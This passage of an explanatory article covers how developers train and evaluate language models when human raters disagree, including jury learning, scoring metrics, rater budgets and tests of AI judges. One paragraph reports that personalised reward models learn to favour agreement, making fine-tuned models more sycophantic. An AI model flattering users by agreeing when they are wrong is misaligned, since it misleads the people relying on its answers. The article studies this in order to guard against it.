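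This approach suits lasting tastes and values, but it can mistake purpose for taste. If someone has only rated phone backgrounds, the model may infer a taste for plain pictures and recommend one for their wall. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) make the general point that a hidden variable can predict choices well without corresponding to a stable value or a social group. They recommend that developers check whether the variable stays the same when they resample the data, and whether it predicts answers to new questions.

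### A chosen panel of modelled raters

Sometimes a product has to make one decision for everybody, such as whether to remove a comment. Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning for these cases in 2022. The developer trains a model to predict how each rater would judge an item, then chooses the makeup of a panel, for example one where half the members are women or half are people the comment targets. For a new item, the model predicts the panel members' judgments and combines them into a verdict. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) credits the method with recovering minority viewpoints that majority voting loses.

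A panel for the college chatbot might have six modelled students who don't need the grant and four who do. The panel chooses A by majority vote but B by average benefit. If the developer wants the chatbot mainly to help low-income students and instead includes six who need the grant and four who don't, B wins by both rules. The developer can state and defend the panel's makeup, whereas in ordinary training the mix depends on who happened to supply the ratings.

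The method needs ratings from many people, linked to the people who gave them, and enough background information about those people to choose a panel. It represents lasting differences between the people or groups in the data. It could cover differences of purpose only if the developer also recorded purposes, for instance by specifying that half the panel wants a phone background.

The predicted judgments may be wrong in ways that the final verdict doesn't show. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups are the same size, and 80% of one and 20% of the other choose an option. A model that reverses these figures still predicts correctly that half of all people choose it. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) raises a similar concern about a related method, which uses separate language models to stand in for parts of the population. The method assumes that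 each model represents its group well, which the paper calls a strong assumption that is difficult to test.

| Replacement | What the data must contain | What the model returns | Variation it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of rewards | Ordinary comparisons; several ratings per pair for the better versions | A range of rewards for each output | Any source, without identifying it |
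| Reward for a purpose | The purpose of each rating | A score for that purpose | Purpose |
| Reward for a rater | Linked ratings from each person | A score for that person | Lasting taste and values |
| Chosen panel | Linked ratings, usually with background details | A verdict and each member's predicted view | Differences between the people modelled |

None of these methods can recover a preference that raters had no chance to express. If all the pictures in the dataset are vivid, we can learn little about who would have preferred a plain one, even from a perfect model of the raters.

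### Effects on trained models

Ali and colleagues tested how different ways of treating ratings change the finished language model. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate responses that a model without safety training gave to prompts about gender. Each person rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on a five-point scale. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

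The researchers compared five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity. They fine-tuned seven open models with direct preference optimization and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. The table shows the change in toxicity from before fine-tuning, where 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| Mean rating, rounded | −0.229 |
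| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only cases where all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting and that disagreement contains meaningful information. How a developer combines ratings can evidently make a large difference to the finished model. But averaging the ratings also removes the disagreement, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The advantage over using one rater's rating may therefore come mostly from combining information from several people, which someone who believes in a single standard would also expect. A majority vote among three people on a five-point scale uses less of that information than the mean does.

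Dataset size may also have affected the results. There were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings, but merging them leaves at most 1,761, and only about 260 responses had unanimous ratings. The weakest result came from the unanimous ratings, which were also the smallest dataset unless the researchers corrected for the difference.

Coarser scales reduced toxicity less. Toxicity changed by −0.242 with a five-point scale, −0.225 with a three-point scale, and −0.198 with a yes-or-no scale that left out neutral ratings. This fits Siththaranjan and colleagues' argument that simple choices lose information about how strongly people feel, although leaving out neutral ratings also reduced the amount of data.

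Who did the rating had a smaller but measurable effect. For these tests, the researchers used equal numbers of ratings from each group.

| Contrast | Quality measured | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 |

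In each contrast, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Women had rated the same responses as more toxic than men did, and liberal and White participants had rated them as less emotionally aware than conservative and Black participants did. The differences between the models may therefore partly reflect how strictly each group used the scale. Raters also disagreed considerably within each group, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity of only 0.33 to 0.44, so a model trained on women's ratings still merges many different views.

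GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, but using it as the only judge assumes that everyone shares one standard of toxicity. The experiment shows that a model's behaviour changes with who rates the outputs and how their ratings are merged, but it can't show whether the women who supplied ratings would prefer the model trained on those ratings.

### Too little data, and too much about each person

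Most people will never rate hundreds of outputs. Each of Ali and colleagues' participants rated five, which is too few to learn much about anyone's taste. A common remedy is partial pooling, which moves an estimate towards the average when little evidence supports that estimate. Suppose someone's ratings suggest that they like plain pictures 2 points more than the average rater. A developer might multiply this difference by n / (n + 20), where n is the number of ratings that person has given. The model would then use a difference of 0.4 points after five ratings and 1.6 points after eighty.

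Grouping people by age or gender gives more data per estimate but can lead a model to predict differences that don't exist. Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing the model on questions that the groups answer alike. If it predicts different answers, it is exaggerating the differences between groups, and personalising its outputs would spread stereotypes.

Personal rewards also raise the privacy problem of linked ratings, because the developer has to keep a profile of each user. A distribution of rewards can be learned without knowing who gave each rating. Purpose is also easier to handle than taste, because a chatbot can ask what a picture is for and then discard the answer. A developer with little data or strict privacy rules may therefore do better to ask about purpose and not try to model taste.

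Personalisation can also lead to flattery. If a user gives high ratings to answers that agree with them, a personal reward model will learn to favour agreement, even when the user is wrong. The fine-tuned models in PRISM-X were already more sycophantic than the original. A developer could personalise only matters of taste and keep one rule for facts and safety, as in the painkiller example. Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests that many disagreements come from matters of taste. Length played a part in 38% of the diverging MultiPref cases they examined and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and formatting in 20% and 32%.

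### Who chooses the weights

When people with different preferences share one output, someone has to decide how much each preference counts. Suppose the college chatbot can also give answer D, which mentions the grant briefly at the end. D is worth 2 to the 60% who don't need the grant and 6 to the 40% who do.

| Answer | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average | Value to the worse-served group |
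|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 3.6 | 2 |

A beats each of the others in a majority vote, B has the highest average, and D is best for the worse-served group. D is also broadly acceptable, and Chua and colleagues warn that picking a single winner can discard such answers. Xu and colleagues point to MaxMin-RLHF, a training method that optimises for the worst-served group. Better reward models would make the numbers in the table more accurate but would not determine which column to use.

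Giving every viewpoint equal weight still leaves the developer with a decision because, as Wu and Bodhwani observe, the result depends on how the developer divides up the viewpoints. If "likes vivid pictures" and "likes plain pictures" each count once, plain pictures get half the weight. Splitting the second into "likes plain colours" and "likes simple shapes" raises this to two thirds, although nobody's taste has changed. Weighting each group by its population avoids this problem if the groups don't overlap and the developer knows their sizes, but it gives small groups little influence.

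Dutta and colleagues, who ran the three-purpose experiment, advise giving more weight to consistent raters. The effect of this depends on how consistency is measured. Raters in their experiment scored each prompt only once, so their consistency could be judged only by how far they agreed with each other. A person with unusual taste would look unreliable by that measure.

In the lake example, seven raters choose Z and three choose Y. Suppose the developer weights each rater by the share of the other nine who agree with them. Each rater who chose Z gets a weight of 6/9, and each who chose Y gets 2/9. This raises Z's share of the vote from 70% to 87.5%, even if the three who chose Y would do so every time they were asked.

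Weighting raters by how consistently they repeat their own answers would treat those three more fairly. But it would penalise a rater who judged an image as a phone background on Monday and as a wall print on Thursday. The developer therefore has to state the purpose both times before treating a changed answer as a sign of unreliability.

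## How to evaluate a model when raters differ

Developers use human ratings to test models as well as to train them. Some tests measure how much people like a model's outputs. Others measure how accurately a model predicts people's ratings, which matters for reward models and AI judges.

Suppose six of ten raters call a picture satisfactory and four do not. One model predicts that 60% of people will find it satisfactory, and another predicts 95%. Both match the majority, so a test based on majority labels marks both as correct. But the second model predicts that only 5% of people will be dissatisfied, when 40% of the raters were.

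### Scoring the predicted split

To tell the two models apart, a developer can compare each prediction with the soft label, which here is 60% satisfactory and 40% unsatisfactory. A common measure is cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −Σ (share of raters who gave the label) · log(predicted probability of the label), summed over the labels.

For the model that predicts 60%, this is −(0.6 · log 0.6 + 0.4 · log 0.4), or about 0.67. For the one that predicts 95%, it is −(0.6 · log 0.95 + 0.4 · log 0.05), or about 1.23. Lower is better. Most of the second model's penalty comes from giving only 5% probability to a label that four raters chose.

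The Manhattan distance is simpler. It adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares:

Manhattan distance = Σ |share of raters who gave the label − predicted probability of the label|.

| Prediction | Matches the majority | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% satisfactory | Yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| 95% satisfactory | Yes | 1.23 | 0.70 |

A perfect prediction always has a Manhattan distance of 0, but its cross-entropy depends on how divided the raters were. It is 0.67 for this picture and 0 for one on which everyone agrees. If nine of ten raters are satisfied, predictions of 80% and 100% both have a Manhattan distance of 0.2. The first has a cross-entropy of 0.36, but the second's is infinite because it gives no probability to a label that one rater chose. The organisers of a contest in predicting disagreement dropped cross-entropy after Rizzi and colleagues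 showed in 2024 that it can behave in counterintuitive ways (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*).

But cross-entropy has an advantage when there are few raters. Suppose 60% of a large population would be satisfied with each of many pictures, and the developer asks one person about each picture. Every soft label is then 100% or 0%. The average cross-entropy is still about 0.67 for the model that predicts 60% and 1.23 for the one that predicts 95%, so the better model is ranked first. The average Manhattan distances are 0.96 and 0.82, which reverses the ranking. With three raters per picture, the distances become 0.46 and 0.74, and the ranking is right again. Even with ten raters, a perfect prediction of the population's split would have an average distance of 0.24, only because ten people rarely split exactly as the population does.

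Cross-entropy therefore suits tests with few raters per item, or uses where overconfidence is harmful. Manhattan distance is better when each item has many raters and the developer wants a result that is easy to interpret and that a single dissenter can't dominate.

Neither measure accounts for the order of the scores on a scale. If every rater gives a picture 4 out of 5, predicting all 5s is a smaller mistake than predicting all 1s, but the Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the predicted ratings would have to move along the scale to match the real ones, so it is 1 for the first prediction and 3 for the second.

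### Results for each purpose and group

When people rate outputs directly, the average can hide differences between purposes and between groups of raters. Suppose a developer tests two image generators and records the share of ratings that are satisfactory. The numbers are invented.

| Ratings | Share of all ratings | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a wall print | 70% | 80% | 70% |
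| For a phone background | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| By people who like vivid pictures | 50% | 86% | 65% |
| By people who like plain pictures | 50% | 56% | 72% |
| All | 100% | 71% | 68.5% |

Generator A has the higher average, but B is better for phone backgrounds and for people who like plain pictures. The overall winner also depends on the mix of purposes in the test, and B would have the higher average if more than 40% of the ratings were for phone backgrounds. Someone choosing a generator for a wallpaper app should use the second row, which they can't do if the developer reports only the last row.

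Smaller groups give less certain results. If people rate 1,000 pictures from each generator, and 300 of each 1,000 are for phone backgrounds, the 15-point gap for phone backgrounds has a standard error of about 4 points. With 100 pictures from each generator, only 30 would be for phone backgrounds, the standard error would be about 13 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. A developer who compares dozens of groups will also find some reversals by chance, so it helps to choose the groups before looking at the results and to publish the number of ratings in each row.

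### Dividing a budget between items and raters

A developer who can afford 1,000 ratings could ask one person about each of 1,000 pictures, or ten people about each of 100. For a plain average score, the first option is better. If each rating comes from a different person, then

variance of the average = variance between items / N + variance between raters / (N × K),

where N is the number of items and K the number of raters per item. The budget fixes N × K, so the second term is the same either way, and the first shrinks as N grows. If both variances are 1, the result is 0.002 for 1,000 pictures with one rater each and 0.011 for 100 pictures with ten. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings. Rankings of systems were consistently more stable when researchers collected one rating for each of n documents than when they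 collected two for each of half as many.

This reasoning doesn't extend to measures that compare distributions of ratings, because one or two people can't show how a population would split. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied the trade-off by simulation at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research. Their simulator works in four steps:

1. For each item, it draws the share of people who would give each answer, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic". The shares follow a distribution fitted to a real dataset.
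2. It draws K human ratings from those shares, and K answers for model A from the same shares. Model A therefore matches people as well as a model can.
3. It draws K answers for model B after mixing random noise into the shares, for example 30% noise.
4. It scores both models against the human ratings, repeats the process 1,000 times, and compares the results with simulations in which the two models do not differ.

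The researchers looked for the smallest total number of ratings needed to show reliably that A is better. They tried totals from 100 to 50,000, with between 1 and 500 raters per item. They fitted the simulator to ratings of toxicity in 107,620 social media comments, safety in 350 chatbot conversations (the DICES dataset), and offensiveness in 4,554 items judged by people from 21 countries (D3code). They also fitted it to ratings of tweets about jobs, using two of the original questions.

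The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result with 30% noise. The number in brackets is the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget. "Accuracy" means agreement with the most common human answer. The distance is the Manhattan distance, which Pandita and colleagues call total variation.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
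| Toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Jobs, point of view | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Jobs, job changes | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

Korn and Welty, two of the researchers, conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026) that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, that more than ten are often necessary, and that about 1,000 ratings can be enough if the developer divides them well. News coverage in April simplified this. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* lists as a key point that benchmarks need at least ten raters per example. But for accuracy, one or two raters per item were best in four of the five cases.

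The large numbers in the last column should also be read with caution. With 120 raters per item, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers only eight comments, and with 240 raters, 250 ratings cover a single tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because the noise affects every item to the same degree, so the difference between the models can show that B is worse on any item. Real models often fail on particular kinds of input, such as sarcasm or a less common language, and a test with eight comments would probably miss those failures.

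Adding raters also did not help consistently. In one set of simulations with 2,500 toxicity ratings and 20% noise, model A beat model B on distance in 86% of tests with one rater per item, 77% with 25 and 87% with 250. With the same numbers of raters, it beat B on accuracy in 86%, 56% and 23% of tests. Confidence intervals for the distance were usually narrowest with ten raters or fewer, so someone estimating the size of the gap between two models may choose a different split between items and raters from someone who only wants to detect a gap.

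Pandita and colleagues could not afford to collect new ratings, so they did not check their recommendations on any. Their simulated models gave individual answers rather than predicted percentages, so their study does not cover the overconfident model in the opening example. That model is a separate reason not to use the distance with one rater per item.

The same people usually rate many items, which raises the number of raters needed. A harsh rater lowers many scores at once, and adding items doesn't cancel this out. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) extended the simulations to track raters from item to item. With mean absolute error as the measure, the best number of raters per item on DICES rose from 40 to 100. Google has released the original simulator, so developers can try it with their own measure and data. They should first set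 a minimum number of items that covers the kinds of input they care about.

### A contest in predicting disagreement

The Learning With Disagreements contests test how well models can predict ratings when people differ. For the 2025 edition, Leonardelli and colleagues supplied four datasets and set two tasks. One was to predict the soft label for each item, and the other was to predict each rater's answer. Fifteen teams took part.

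In one dataset, four people scored how similar in meaning the two questions in each pair were, from −5 to 5. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", their scores were −1, −3, 5 and 4. The mean, 1.25, is not close to any of them. The other datasets cover sarcasm in short replies, irony in social media posts in nine languages, and whether one sentence follows from another.

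The table compares the best result on each dataset with a baseline that always predicts the most frequent answer or soft label. Lower scores are better. The scales differ, so only results from the same dataset and task are comparable.

| Dataset | Soft labels, best | Soft labels, baseline | Individual ratings, best | Individual ratings, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
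| Irony | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
| Same meaning | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| One sentence follows from another | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

For irony, the best system got 28.9% of individual ratings wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and was the only system to beat the baseline significantly. The irony data came from 506 raters, with about five ratings per item, so there is relatively little evidence about each person's habits.

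The results were much better for the last two datasets, where the same four people rated all 500 items and explained their answers. The leading systems used these explanations. A developer who does the same should check that the model never sees an explanation for the rating it has to predict, because an explanation such as "these questions ask about different things" reveals the rating.

The three best teams overall predicted individual ratings first and then combined them into soft labels. For the winning team, examples of a rater's earlier answers greatly improved predictions, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Nationality and ethnicity did help another team, which used a smaller model. Leonardelli and colleagues point out that every rater in the test also appeared in the training data. The contest therefore didn't test whether a system could predict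 a new rater's answers, which a developer with new users would need it to do.

### Seven things to test

A soft label of 60% to 40% doesn't show why people disagreed, so a model can predict it perfectly and still respond badly. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons. An input is ambiguous if it lacks information that people need to interpret it, such as what a picture is for. An input is polyphonic if people understand it the same way and still hold different valid views. For example, the meaning of "I hate boomers" is clear, but people disagree about whether boomers can be a target of hate speech.

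A chatbot should clarify an ambiguous request or cover its possible readings. More information will not settle a polyphonic question, so there the chatbot should recognise the different views. Both cases could produce the same soft label, and then neither cross-entropy nor a distance measure would show that a model had confused them.

Khurana and colleagues propose that a model should:

1. recognise when people's judgments will differ;
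2. recognise whether the input is ambiguous, polyphonic or both;
3. recognise the reason for the differences;
4. predict the judgments accurately;
5. match how common each view is;
6. represent all perspectives, including those of minorities;
7. express the differences without making the answer harder to use.

Some of these requirements can conflict. If 90% of people hold one view and 10% another, a model that predicts 100% and 0% has a Manhattan distance of only 0.2 from the actual split, but it omits the minority view. A chatbot that lists every view could overwhelm someone who asked a simple question. Khurana and colleagues leave open how widely held a view must be before a model should mention it.

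They then looked at how 64 papers evaluated models on subjective tasks. Most papers focused on predicting judgments accurately and covered only one or two of the seven requirements. None explicitly tested whether a model could recognise the type of subjectivity, only one directly tested whether it could identify the reason, and none tested how a model should express differences to the user. The sample was not exhaustive, and only one researcher classified each paper, so the proportions are approximate. The lack of tests for how to express differences still matters for chatbots, because their users see a written answer rather than a set of percentages.

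### When several ratings are defensible

Raters sometimes disagree because the task allows only one answer. A rater may think a comment could reasonably count as either toxic or not toxic, but has to choose. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes such cases to items that lack context or tasks that rely on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype".

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can lead developers to choose the wrong AI judge. Developers normally test a judge by merging several human ratings into one correct label per item and counting how often the judge agrees with that label. The paper compares forced choice, in which a rater picks a single answer, with a response set, in which a rater marks every answer they consider reasonable.

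Suppose people and two AI judges assess similar comments, with these invented results.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Choose "toxic" if forced | Accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Judge 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Judge 2 | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

People who consider both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable give the writer the benefit of the doubt and choose "not toxic". Judge 1 considers the same answers reasonable as people do, but chooses "toxic" when both are. When only one answer is allowed, judge 2 matches people perfectly and judge 1 appears to perform poorly. But if the developer wants to hide comments for which at least half of people consider "toxic" a reasonable answer, judge 1 makes the right decision and judge 2 makes the wrong one.

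An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describes how people's views turn into recorded choices:

recorded choices = F · E · θ.

θ is the share of raters who would settle on each response set after careful thought. The matrix E describes how often they mark a different set by mistake, and F describes which answer they pick when they accept more than one. In this model, all raters have the same error rates and pick between acceptable answers in the same way. You can't determine θ from forced choices alone. In the example, people and judge 2 make identical forced choices even though they accept different answers.

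In Guerdan and colleagues' final experiments, which used 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, the usual method could select a judge that performed up to 31% worse than the one their method selected. That was the largest gap, so many choices of judge would matter less. A developer can reduce the problem by letting raters mark every acceptable answer, as Chua and colleagues' Malaysian participants did, or by adding a "maybe" option for when both answers are reasonable.

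### AI judges in place of varied raters

A developer who wants to replace human raters needs to know when an AI judge is good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this. At least three people rate 50 to 100 examples. The researcher sets aside one person's ratings and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining people at least as well as that person does, then repeats this for each person. The test allows the judge to do somewhat worse than the person because the judge is cheaper and faster.

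Calderon and colleagues tested six language models and four ways of prompting them on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one combination of model and prompting method passed. Results varied with both the model and the prompt, so one pass on a dataset doesn't mean that any other combination would pass too. The models date from 2024, and newer ones might pass more often.

A judge can pass this kind of test because it doesn't vary as people do. Suppose 70% of people prefer picture Z to picture Y. A judge that always chooses Z agrees with a random person 70% of the time, while two random people agree only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the time. The judge therefore agrees with people more often than a typical person does, but a panel of ten copies would all choose Z, leaving the 30% who prefer Y unrepresented. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that accounts for minority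 opinions, which would suit such tasks better.

Judges that pass can also be unstable. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether irrelevant images change the labels that AI judges give to text. The judges labelled 200 sentences with phrases such as "kicked the bucket", which can mean that someone died or kicked an actual bucket, using four labels from fully figurative to fully literal. They saw each sentence without an image, with an image of the correct meaning, and with an image of the other meaning. They were told to ignore the images.

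Seven of the 13 judges passed the alternative annotator test in at least one setting, but only two passed at the strictness recommended for the raters involved. For the seven that passed, adding an image of the correct meaning changed 15.9% of labels, and adding a misleading image changed 14.7%. Keeping the image but deleting the instruction to ignore it changed only 8.8%.

Adding an image barely changed overall accuracy. Across all 13 judges, agreement with the majority of human raters was 54.4% without an image, 53.7% with a correct one and 54.7% with a misleading one. About as many labels became right as became wrong, and since there were four possible labels, some presumably changed from one wrong answer to another. Most of the changes did not follow the meaning shown in the image. Most were also small. When the seven judges gave different labels with the two images, both labels were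 on the same side of the line between figurative and literal 71% of the time.

The experiment can't show that people would be steadier, because each person saw only one version of a given sentence. The repeat ratings described earlier also show that people change their answers when asked again. But the experiment does show that a passing result applies to a judge with the particular prompt and presentation tested, and that many labels can change while the average stays the same. Those changes would affect a developer who uses individual labels, for example to decide which comments to remove, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

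An AI judge can also score the same output differently from one run to the next, as Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette*. The spread of its scores may be unrelated to the spread of people's opinions, so a developer should not treat ten runs of a judge as ten raters, and should at least check whether the judge's answers vary most on the items people disagree about most. Khurana and colleagues describe a suitable measure, the correlation between the entropy of the human ratings and the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy is 0 when all the answers are the same and highest when they are evenly split.

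AI judges can stand in for people on tasks where one standard applies and a test on the developer's own data supports using them. There is much less evidence that they can stand in for a varied population. The results of the Learning With Disagreements contest suggest that a judge could do better if it received examples of each rater's earlier answers. The developer would still need to collect those answers from people and test the judge on people whose answers were not in its training data.

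### Rewarding error and prejudice

Matching people's ratings can also reward a model for repeating their mistakes. Suppose an answer contains a false claim about a drug, and seven of ten raters notice. One model gives a 70% probability that the claim is false, and another gives 99%. The first model has a lower, and so better, cross-entropy against the raters' judgments (0.61 versus 1.39), but the second does much better against the facts (0.01 versus 0.36). Where a fact can be checked, the developer should use it as the target and treat the raters' split only as information about what people notice.

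For tasks without such a check, a second round of judgments can remove some errors. Leonardelli and colleagues describe a project that did this, VariErr, which supplied the contest's dataset on whether one sentence follows from another. Four people labelled 500 items and wrote 1,933 explanations. They then judged whether each label and its explanation were valid, which produced 7,732 further judgments. A developer can drop a label that the person who gave it no longer considers valid, and keep a minority label that its rater still defends for a good reason. Four extra judgments per explanation are expensive, so this may be practical only for a test set.

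Prejudice is hard to remove from ratings because people may hold it consistently and defend it. Suppose three of ten raters call a polite message rude because of the writer's dialect. A model that predicts a 30% chance of "rude" describes these raters accurately, which could help someone studying discrimination. But a moderation filter that hides messages based on such ratings would discriminate against people who write in that dialect.

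The developer can score these two uses separately. For a model meant to describe public opinion, the soft label is the right target. For a filter, the developer can set a rule that dialect must not affect the decision, then test the filter on pairs of messages that differ only in dialect and count how often its decision changes. Omar and colleagues used the same kind of test with images, changing only something irrelevant so that the correct label stayed the same. The test doesn't require unprejudiced raters, but someone has to decide which differences are irrelevant and check that rewriting a message in another dialect hasn't changed its meaning.
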